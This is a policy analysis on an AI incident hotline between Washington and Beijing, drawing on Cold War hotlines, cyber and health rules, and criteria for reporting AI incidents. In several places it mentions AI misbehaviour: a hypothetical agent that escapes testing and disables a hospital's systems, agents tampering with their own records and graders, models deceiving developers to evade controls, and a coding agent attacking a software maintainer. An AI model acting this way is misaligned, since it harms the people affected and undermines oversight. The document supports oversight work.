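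To use the defence line in a crisis, an American defence secretary or general asks to speak to a Chinese counterpart, who can decline. Unlike a written notification, a call lets the people who command the forces question each other and clear up a misunderstanding in minutes. But nothing gets through unless a senior person agrees to talk, whereas an e-mail or standard notification arrives whether or not the recipient wants it. Less is public about the defence line's staffing and testing than about the lines to Moscow.

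Military lines can also connect people at a lower level. In March 2022 the American and Russian militaries opened a telephone line to keep their forces apart during the war in Ukraine. Officers on such a line deal with immediate practical problems, such as an aircraft's path, without having to settle the underlying political dispute.

### Agreements on when to use a line

The 1963 memorandum let the United States and the Soviet Union each decide what counted as an emergency. Later agreements specified more precisely when to communicate. According to FAS's *Hotline*, one working group dealt with nuclear accidents during the strategic arms talks of the early 1970s, while a similar group worked on improving the hotline. The two governments concluded agreements on both subjects at the same time, in September 1971.

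The accidents agreement requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference. Both notification requirements apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The parties are to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline.

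This agreement is a useful model for AI because it covers events that a government does not yet understand. An official who sees interference in a warning system must report it before knowing who caused it. The difficulty is that this duty applies only if the event could create a risk of war. The official has to judge how the other side might react, and may have good reasons to keep an embarrassing accident secret.

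The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more common danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, and pilots had been flying low over the other side's ships. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. They also agreed to report collisions and other incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and to meet every year to review them. This let the navies settle many incidents without involving the two countries' leaders.

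The missile launch agreement of 1988 is the simplest. At least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, each country must tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area through the risk reduction centres. Because every such launch must be reported, officials do not have to decide whether it looks threatening. Governments also have to choose between a clear trigger and one that relies on judgement when they write rules on disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents.

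### Cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents, the closest precedent for AI accidents. They agreed to use the risk reduction centres to ask each other about cyber incidents of national concern. They also set up a phone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior Russian security official, and arranged for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical information.

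If American engineers traced an intrusion in a power company to Russian computers, the U.S. government could ask Russia about it within hours. Russia might reply that it knew nothing and was investigating, or that criminals had taken over the computers. An AI line would have to carry similar questions.

The Obama administration made the best-known use of the cyber channel on 31 October 2016, when it warned Moscow against interfering in the US presidential election eight days later. American officials had already accused the Russian government of directing the theft of political e-mails. The equipment and staff delivered the message, but Russia continued to deny any involvement, and outsiders cannot tell whether the warning changed its plans. A channel meant for clearing up misunderstandings can do little more than deliver a threat when one government is sure that the other acted deliberately.

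Governments have rarely used these cyber arrangements. Figures that the American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov show 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022. These include messages under a separate arrangement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose first notification reported the SolarWinds hack of American government networks. In the same six years the centre handled nearly 13,000 notifications under New START. The treaty required a message after many ordinary events, while the cyber rules mostly let each government decide whether to ask.

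In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the United States nor China would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. They also set up regular talks on cybercrime and promised a hotline, which opened in 2016. The hotline was meant for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with an investigation, so it was better suited to stalled police requests than to an intrusion that looked like the start of an attack.

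Neither arrangement required a government to report its own mistakes. A country could ask about an intrusion it had suffered, but the country responsible had no clear duty to disclose it before being asked. This is a serious gap for AI incidents because a company may know that its agent has escaped well before the victim notices.

### Crises between Washington and Moscow

Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. A message from Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin reached Washington at 7:59 in the morning. The hotline had been running for nearly four years, and operators had tested it every day, but Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had assumed that it ended in the White House. He then discovered that it ended in the Pentagon and ordered a quick connection between the two buildings.

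The two sides exchanged 19 more messages during the six-day war. In most of them, they explained their intentions or where their fleets were going, as Soviet and American warships came dangerously close to each other in the Mediterranean. Three messages concerned the *Liberty*, an American spy ship that Israeli forces had attacked. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. But on 10 June Kosygin used the line to warn of military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

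Washington and Moscow used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but they still came close to a confrontation. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to the region unilaterally, and the United States put its forces on alert around the world. A ceasefire and pressure on Israel and Egypt helped end the crisis within days. The leaders were also communicating through ambassadors, so it is hard to say how much the hotline contributed.

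Neither side is known to have used the Washington-Moscow hotline in some of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, including November 1979, when American warning computers wrongly indicated a full Soviet missile attack, and NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. During Able Archer, American leaders did not realise how alarmed the Soviet leadership was, so they had no obvious reason to send a reassuring message.

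The technical centres provide the clearest example of success. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia." The centre had no prepared form for a terrorist attack on New York, but its staff were on duty and its line was working.

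In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. They had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the message never reached the operators of Russia's early warning system. When the rocket appeared on their screens, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert and, for several minutes, considered whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. This seems likely because the centre is part of the defence ministry, although a message can still get lost within a single ministry.

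### Unanswered calls to Beijing

Freeman and McFarland compared American attempts to reach Chinese leaders and commanders in several crises. Some attempts used ordinary channels because the defence line did not yet exist or because the two militaries were communicating at sea.

| Year | Crisis | Outcome of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days |
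| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The vessel acknowledged radio messages and then ignored them |
| 2020 | Beijing feared that Trump would start a crisis before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
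| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Milley and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon over its coast | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined Austin's call |

In some accounts of the 2001 collision, American officials also tried the presidential line, without success. The delay mattered because the damaged American plane had landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew and secret equipment on board.

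After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks with the United States between military commanders, on defence policy and on maritime safety. These talks are supposed to keep the two militaries from colliding by accident, and China cancelled them while it was holding large exercises around Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication in November 2023. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* discusses a later phone call between the two countries' regional commanders.

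The balloon case shows that the two governments understood the defence line differently. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, the Pentagon regretted missing a chance to discuss the matter before it became a diplomatic dispute. China's defence ministry confirmed that Wei had declined the call, and it blamed American behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported that a senior Pentagon official told the US Senate that the difficulty of reaching China's military in a crisis was "really dangerous".

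One reason Chinese officials and scholars distrust hotlines is that a hotline may encourage the United States to take risks near China, because it expects to be able to resolve any crisis by phone. When Washington sought a new military line in 2021, a defence ministry spokesman said that it should not ask for one while building up its forces in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The objection has some logic, since a country that wants American ships to stay away gains little from making their visits safer.

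Chinese officers also have less freedom to answer. A general who speaks to the Americans before the leadership has chosen a position could face accusations of foreign influence, and that decision can take days. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain bargaining power, so silence may sometimes be deliberate.

However, China does answer when it wants the information. In 2020 Beijing feared an American attack and had good reason to listen to Milley. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had already passed Beijing's concerns to the Pentagon. In 2023 it saw no imminent attack, and a friendly call might have made it seem to accept the destruction of its balloon. An AI accident could resemble either case. Beijing would probably want to hear that an American agent had entered one of its networks by mistake, but it might be slower to discuss a Chinese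 agent in an American network.

Military talks resumed well before the autumn of 2026. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that a working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China's navy called the Shanghai exchanges "candid, practical and constructive", according to Arab News (2026). The meetings let officers review incidents and get to know each other, but they are weak evidence that China would use a crisis line in a future crisis, because it has often negotiated over such lines in calm periods and then not used them.

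### Do hotlines prevent wars?

Supporters of hotlines often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. Freeman and McFarland recall that in 1983 US Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the hotline between them "invaluable in major crises". His view deserves some weight because he had read the messages, which the public had not, but his department was asking for a better hotline at the time.

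The absence of war is weak evidence that hotlines work. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1% a year without a hotline and 0.5% with one, the world would have about a 55% chance of avoiding such a war for 60 years without the hotline and a 74% chance with it. Avoiding war is the more likely outcome in both cases, so 60 years without one only slightly favors the view that the hotline helps.

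Governments that want to avoid war are more likely to set up a hotline and also more likely to settle a crisis peacefully, so a simple comparison between pairs of countries with and without hotlines would overstate how much hotlines help.

The declassified hotline messages from 1967 show what each leader told the other, when the messages arrived and how often the two sides explained their movements. Historians can compare them with military orders and minutes of meetings to see whether a message changed anyone's mind, but they cannot know how the crisis would have gone without the hotline. Governments have never published a complete list of the hotline's uses, and officials may be quicker to release records of a success than of a threat or a failure.

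Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented accidental escalation, but they conclude that the centres have been effective, mainly because of the contrast between 2001 and 1995. Gottemoeller negotiated New START and ran the State Department bureau responsible for the American centre, which gives her expertise but also a stake in the centre's reputation. The two cases show that a warning can arrive or go missing, but not whether Russia would have misread the American alert in 2001 if the message had failed. President Vladimir Putin was already friendly enough to be the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day.

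Part of the disagreement is about what a hotline is for. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) found several competing ideas of communication in official accounts of nuclear hotlines. A hotline might pass on facts, show that a leader takes a crisis seriously, or help two sides bargain. Testing how quickly messages arrive would help assess the first use but reveal little about the others. Another article on US-China crises, in War on the Rocks, likewise described it as unclear which mechanisms would make conflict less likely.

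Researchers could learn more by running crisis simulations in which some teams have a working line and others have it cut off, then comparing how often each group escalates. Students or retired officials would not feel the fear and responsibility of a real crisis, but a large and repeated difference would still be informative. Simulations could also test the Chinese worry that a hotline makes leaders bolder. There is little direct evidence for or against it.

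A hotline could help leaders stop a nuclear war before it spread, which might save more lives than all the line's peacetime uses, but this most important use remains untested. The line's terminals are in or near the capitals that an enemy would attack, and its satellites and cables might fail too.

The case for a hotline therefore rests mostly on common sense. Hotlines are cheap, they have carried useful messages, and governments sometimes need to explain alarming events quickly. These reasons justify building one, but not taking greater risks because it exists.

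### What to copy from the older lines

A new line should carry written messages, with a telephone as an addition. Text gives translators time to work and reduces the danger of a careless remark. It also suits a system in which junior officials cannot speak for their government. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion that the recipient should be able to confirm receipt without replying formally. A Chinese duty officer could then acknowledge a warning about an AI agent while the leadership was still deciding what to say.

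An AI hotline also needs regular use. The American and Russian operators kept communicating during the war in Ukraine because treaties and tests gave them messages to send every day. An AI hotline used only for disasters could stay silent for years, and its first real message might reach people who had never handled one. Governments could also use it for small incidents, technical questions and scheduled exercises. Routine use would make answering a call less politically significant, which might matter in Beijing, where answering a rare emergency call can look like a concession.

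Tests must check that messages reach the people who can act on them. In 1967 the cable worked but ended in the wrong building, and in 1995 the warning reached the wrong ministry and went no further. Some tests of an AI line should therefore continue past the operators to the cyber defenders who would search for the agent and the commanders who might otherwise retaliate. The operators also need permission to send an agreed type of warning without waiting for a minister.

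Keeping the line out of political disputes would help. Governments could promise to maintain it even when they suspend other contacts, though such a promise is easy to break. Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpartisan American official who would stay in post when administrations change, and continued meetings between retired officers and scholars. These people could pass on a warning if the official line went unanswered, but they could not commit their governments to anything.

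Finally, the rules for using the line should depend on observable facts wherever possible. Officials can announce a missile launch without debate because everyone knows what a launch is. An escaped AI agent is harder to recognise, and its developer may need days to find out what it did. A rule for AI will probably need a few clear triggers, such as unauthorised access to a foreign network, and a broader duty to report events that nobody can yet explain.

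## Deciding which AI incidents require an alert

If a hotline has no written notification threshold, each government has to decide case by case what to report. Officials have good reasons to stay silent, because a message may embarrass their country, expose a company's secrets or turn out to be wrong. Governments sent few messages under the cyber arrangements that left this choice mostly to them. Requiring them to report everything would also fail, because AI systems go wrong every day and a duty officer who has read hundreds of trivial notices will read the next one less carefully.

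### Missed incidents and false alarms

Suppose a government learns of 1,000 AI incidents a year, five of them critical. A strict test might flag three of the five along with ten harmless events. The other government would receive 13 alerts and not be told about two critical incidents. A loose test might flag all five along with 200 harmless events, so only one alert in 41 would concern a critical incident.

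The right threshold for sending an alert depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed incident does harm M, officials should send an alert whenever the probability that the incident is critical exceeds F/(F + M). For example, if a missed incident does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, they should send an alert for anything with more than a 1% chance of being critical.

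But a false alarm embarrasses the sender, while much of the harm from a missed incident falls on the receiver. A sender that considers a missed incident only four times as bad as a false alarm would wait to send an alert until the probability passed 20%. Two governments therefore have reason to agree on a threshold beforehand, even if they trust each other's competence.

### Four questions about an outbreak

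The International Health Regulations, which member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, contain the best-developed threshold of this kind. Each country has a national focal point, an office that stays in contact with WHO at all times. According to WHO's *Reporting events*, countries assess a health event by asking four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
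- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO within 24 hours if it answers yes to two or more of the four questions. The *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, annexed to the regulations, also lists four diseases that countries must always report, without applying the questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. The questions also apply to events whose cause is still unknown, so a country cannot wait for a laboratory to explain an outbreak before assessing it.

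The country itself decides what is "serious" or "significant". Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the 24 hours begin only when the country has finished its assessment. WHO expects the assessment to take no more than 48 hours, but the article on notification sets no such limit. The United States, India, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia proposed adding one (WHO, 2023). The amendments that countries adopted in 2024 left it out, so a reluctant health ministry can still delay a notice by prolonging its assessment. Still, the United States and Russia asked for almost the same deadline, which is encouraging for AI talks.

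Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, for example, the British focal point seeks approval from the health department and notifies WHO within 24 hours of doctors confirming a case of an always-notifiable disease. It can choose to discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO earlier. For other events, the focal point and disease experts together make the first judgement about international impact.

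WHO's Director-General makes the final decision on whether an event is an international emergency, after consulting the country concerned and a committee of experts. Until then, WHO generally does not pass the country's report on to other governments, so the country risks less by reporting early and honestly. A direct line between Washington and Beijing has no such intermediary, so the first foreign government to learn of an accident would be the sender's main rival.

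Under the 2024 amendments, a country that has too little information to answer the four questions "should" consult WHO, where the older text said "may". The amendments took effect for some countries only in September 2026, according to WHO (2024), so countries have little experience with them.

The regulations have failed mainly when governments did not follow them. A review of seven major reports on Ebola, described in the encyclopaedia article *International Health Regulations*, named poor compliance as a major reason for the slow response. In December 2019, WHO staff learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, and then had to ask Beijing for details. According to the same encyclopaedia article, governments may hesitate to report an outbreak if they expect inappropriate travel and trade restrictions in response. A government might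 likewise hesitate to report a runaway AI agent for fear that other countries will ban its companies' products.

### Radiation that crosses a border

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which took effect within weeks and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

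The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) requires notice if an accident has released or may release radioactive material across a border in a way that could affect another country's safety. A small leak near a border might therefore require notice even though a meltdown whose radiation stays inside the building does not. Governments use the seven-level scale for nuclear events, introduced four years later, to inform the public, not to decide whether to notify other countries.

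The state responsible must notify affected countries "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. The first message needs to cover only what happened, when and where. The state then sends further details, including the "assumed or established" cause, as they become available, so officials can report an accident before they understand it. Each country must also keep a contact point available at all times. An AI agreement could copy nearly all of these rules.

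The convention sets no figure for how much radiation is significant, and the country where the accident happened makes the first estimate. Its list of covered facilities includes reactors, fuel plants and waste stores. Reporting is voluntary for accidents outside the list, such as those involving nuclear weapons. A country that disagrees with another's decision may also be unable to challenge it in court. China, for example, declared that it would not accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice for disputes under the convention, according to the IAEA.

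In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. French and German scientists traced it to the region around the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government ever reported one. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could have argued that the convention did not apply.

At least Europeans knew that something had happened, because anyone with the right instruments can measure radiation. A hospital can detect an intrusion into its network but may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent was responsible, or which company was running the agent. A notification rule for AI would therefore depend more on the sender's honesty.

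### Eight criteria for AI

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a threshold for AI incidents. The researchers, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, reviewed AI laws and the rules of other industries, and narrowed 27 possible tests to eight criteria, which officials apply in order. The outcome is "discard" if no international response is needed, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, or "escalate" if governments should mobilise a joint response. Alerting and escalating would both involve a message to another government.

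1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If assessors are reasonably sure that it did not, they discard the incident.
2. Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Has one of three extreme dangers arisen? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them means immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed.
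4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in separate models.
5. How severe is the harm? Officials escalate if it reaches level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
6. Is the harm crossing borders? Officials escalate if it has occurred in at least two countries, or if it is still spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it. Other cross-border spread leads to an alert.
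7. Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, officials escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4, caused by a fault that other systems may share? If so, officials send an alert. They discard whatever remains.

Officials need only recognise one of the three dangers in the third criterion to know that it requires an alert, as with the four always-notifiable diseases. The later criteria require more judgement. Intent is not a criterion because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. The health regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

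### Ten cases

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases and on altered versions of them.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Grok users created sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
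| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, including some deaths | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Other agents might do worse |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
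| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later attacked a Canadian school | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funded a propaganda campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A Russian-linked network published false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which investigators could trace the AI system's role. They also gave sensible results for the Moltbook incident. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, which an attacker could have used to impersonate AI agents. The company secured the database within hours, so little harm occurred, and the incident would have been discarded without the near-miss criterion. In an altered version where thieves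 used the tokens to move money, the incident was escalated.

The paper proposes to exclude no field, but contradicts this by discarding the Israeli targeting systems, probably the most harmful in the set, because they are military. Gomez and colleagues suggest referring such cases to another body. Excluding military incidents would be a serious flaw in a hotline between Washington and Beijing, because a malfunctioning military drone is one of the accidents that most need a quick explanation.

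The Grok case shows how much room for judgement remains. One passage in the paper says the images met the severity criterion once assessors considered them together. Another rates their combined severity at level 3, below the threshold, and attributes the escalation to their spread across borders. Researchers with no deadline recorded two explanations for the same result, so duty officers working at night could easily reach different results.

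The criteria were designed to identify incidents that deserve an international response, not to determine which governments should take part. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state, so an American message to Beijing would have gone to the suspected attacker.

The ten cases are also weak evidence about false alarms. Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover different dangers and borderline questions, so the five escalations do not mean that half of all AI incidents would require an alert. A better trial would give several hundred ordinary incidents to officials from different countries and count how many they flagged and how often they agreed. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and propose exercises involving several organisations.

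### Incidents that a threshold can miss

Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, are most worried about incidents that never reach the threshold for reporting. AI laws often require companies to report an incident only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to consequences such as death or injury. The developer can detect the theft but probably can't see what the thieves do with the model in another country. Gomez and Machado point out that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

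Another weakness is judging incidents one at a time. A single false news story or abusive image rarely concerns a foreign government, but millions of them might. EU rules offer a remedy by requiring banks and other financial firms to check every month whether smaller computer failures with the same cause add up to a major incident over six months. AI companies would find this harder because similar failures can appear in rival companies' models, and the companies can't see each other's records.

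Legal language can also be hard to apply quickly. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. An engineer watching an agent misbehave cannot determine whether that has happened, a question that could take a court months to settle. The researchers recommend choosing measurable substitutes for such legal criteria in advance and testing them on real cases.

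Some harm never starts or stops clearly enough to count as an incident. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly half a million people, showed signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because people use ChatGPT worldwide, this harm would always meet the cross-border criterion, and governments would have to keep it permanently escalated or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues prefer to set a normal range and respond to unusual rises, as banks do with fraud. This makes sense for public health, but a gradual rise in distress among users does not need a government hotline.

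A threshold also cannot help if the people applying it lack the facts about an incident. In more than a third of recent AI incidents, the developer is unknown, according to research that Gomez and colleagues cite. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian propaganda campaign, which had produced no warning in any AI developer's systems. In other cases, only the developer sees the danger at first, so domestic reporting deadlines affect how soon its government can apply a threshold.

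### Harm, access and sensitive targets

The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it causes harm. Gomez and colleagues report that it classified near misses as hazards because experts could not reliably distinguish them from other harmless events. This is reasonable for a database, where an analyst can correct an entry later, but a hotline also has to carry warnings about near misses.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published its triggers, but American analysts have suggested some. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would cover many OECD hazards as well as incidents, and a company could often confirm it from its own logs before anyone knew the consequences. On its own, this trigger is too broad, because it would also cover an agent that bypasses a newspaper's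 paywall, and reports of such cases would soon overwhelm the hotline.

Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which is closer to the OECD's idea of a serious incident. This threshold would keep the number of messages low, but the warning would come after the damage. Sisson proposed informing both leaders quickly about incidents affecting nuclear command systems and similarly critical infrastructure. That rule determines who should receive a message, but its list of targets could also serve as a threshold for sending one.

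These suggestions can be combined. Governments could require an immediate alert about any unauthorised access to a short list of targets, such as nuclear command, missile warning, power grids and hospitals. For everything else, they could require an alert only after serious harm or when a developer loses control of its system. Access to a listed target would always be reported, as cases of the four always-notifiable diseases are. Trespassing on ordinary websites would not require an alert on its own.

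### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company in country A is testing an AI agent. At 2 a.m. the agent escapes its test environment, enters a hospital's network in country B, and shuts down the systems for admissions and laboratory results. The hospital diverts ambulances and postpones 40 operations. The company notices at 5 a.m. but cannot stop the agent until 7. By evening the hospital has restored its records from backups, and no patient has died.

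Officials in country A can adapt the health questions by replacing "public health" with "essential services". The impact is serious and the event is unusual, so they answer yes to two questions, which is enough to require a notice. They do not need to decide whether the agent might spread or whether country B might ban the company's products.

The 2026 criteria give different results at 6 a.m. and 8 a.m. At 6 a.m. the company knows about the agent and cannot shut it down, so officials escalate under the third criterion. By 8 a.m. that danger has passed. Assuming there were no related incidents, officials then assess the severity of the harm, which they might put at level 3, a significant impact that requires intervention. The sixth and seventh criteria do not apply because the harm has occurred in only one country, is no longer spreading and is not permanent.

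That leaves the near-miss criterion. Officials send an alert if they think patients could easily have died and other companies' agents might have the same fault. If they decide the hospital was never close to a disaster, they discard the incident.

| Situation | Health questions | Criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Any unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stops the agent before it disrupts anything | Doubtful: unusual but not serious | Alert or discard | Notify |
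| 6 a.m.: systems are down and the company cannot stop the agent | Notify | Escalate | Notify |
| 8 a.m.: the agent has stopped and the hospital is recovering | Notify | Alert or discard | Notify |

The results at 8 a.m. differ because the health questions are about whether an event is serious and surprising, while most of the 2026 criteria are about how much harm has occurred and whether it is still spreading. The sixth criterion counts the countries that have suffered harm, so if an agent from country A harms only country B, that counts as one country, even though the accident already involves two governments.

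The health regulations also have weaknesses in this case. If officials in country A took 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to report it, the report would arrive three days after the hospital's systems failed. The regulations also tell countries to report events within their own territory, so the duty could fall on country B, the victim. The nuclear convention is a better model here because it places the duty on the state with jurisdiction over the facility where the accident began.

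Neither the health questions nor the 2026 criteria cover the risk that country B might mistake the intrusion for an attack, although preventing that mistake is the main reason for having a direct line. Officials in country A could dismiss the incident at 8 a.m. while country B's cyber command was planning retaliation. The 1971 Soviet-American accidents agreement did include the risk of war in its test. Two governments could make that risk easier to judge by telling each other in advance which kinds of system they consider most sensitive. They could name broad categories, such as hospitals and power grids, without revealing where their most valuable networks are.

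## Getting incident reports from companies to governments

Officials can apply a notification threshold only to incidents they know about, and developers hold most of the evidence. A government whose companies haven't told it about an intrusion can't report it over a hotline, and can only reply that it doesn't know if a rival asks.

### From an alert to a ministry

AI developers run automated monitors that alert staff when a model does something unexpected during training or testing. Someone on call then has to decide whether the alert matters. This can be hard. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the model is supposed to attack systems, so an alert may mean only that it is doing its task.

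If staff suspect a real escape, they have to find out where the agent went. The logs may show that it contacted an outside address, but not who owns the system there or what happened to it. Until someone works this out, the company cannot know which country to warn.

The matter then goes to people who can speak for the company. Under a framework OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, its researchers report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

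A company's report goes to the agency named in the law, and that agency may have no connection with a hotline. In California it is the Office of Emergency Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the state may share the report with the federal government but does not have to. Someone in Washington must then recognise that the incident concerns another country and take it to the officials who run the hotline. At each step, someone can decide that the incident is too small to pass on.

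### Reporting duties in law

Several governments now require companies to report incidents, or soon will. The deadlines range from one hour to 15 days.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority in the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
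| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories that provide the most capable models | Serious incidents involving those models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Signing is voluntary, but the legal duty behind the code has applied since August 2025 |
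| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
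| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Organisations that run networks in China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | The provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force since November 2025 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new European dates, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date for New York.

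The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. An analysis of SB 53 by a California State Assembly committee described the deadline as 15 days from the incident, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the enacted law counts the 15 days from discovery. A deadline that runs from the incident can pass before the company knows that anything happened, while one that runs from discovery may never start if the company doesn't look for incidents.

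The rules also leave out many of the events that a hotline is for. SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, so this category would not include an agent that breaks into a foreign network without hurting anyone. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A cautious company might use it to report the break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with their own records. A company that did not want to report it could answer that the attempts mostly targeted automated graders and never affected the logs OpenAI's monitors use, as OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident.

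The European code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits such cases better. However, an unreleased model did all or most of the work in both of the 2026 cases described below, and it is less clear how far a European duty applies to a model that its developer never offers in Europe.

The Chinese measures require the fastest reporting, and they let an organisation report the basic facts before it knows the cause. But they are written mainly for organisations whose networks suffer the incident. A Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into an American hospital's network might have no clear duty to report it if the developer's own systems kept running.

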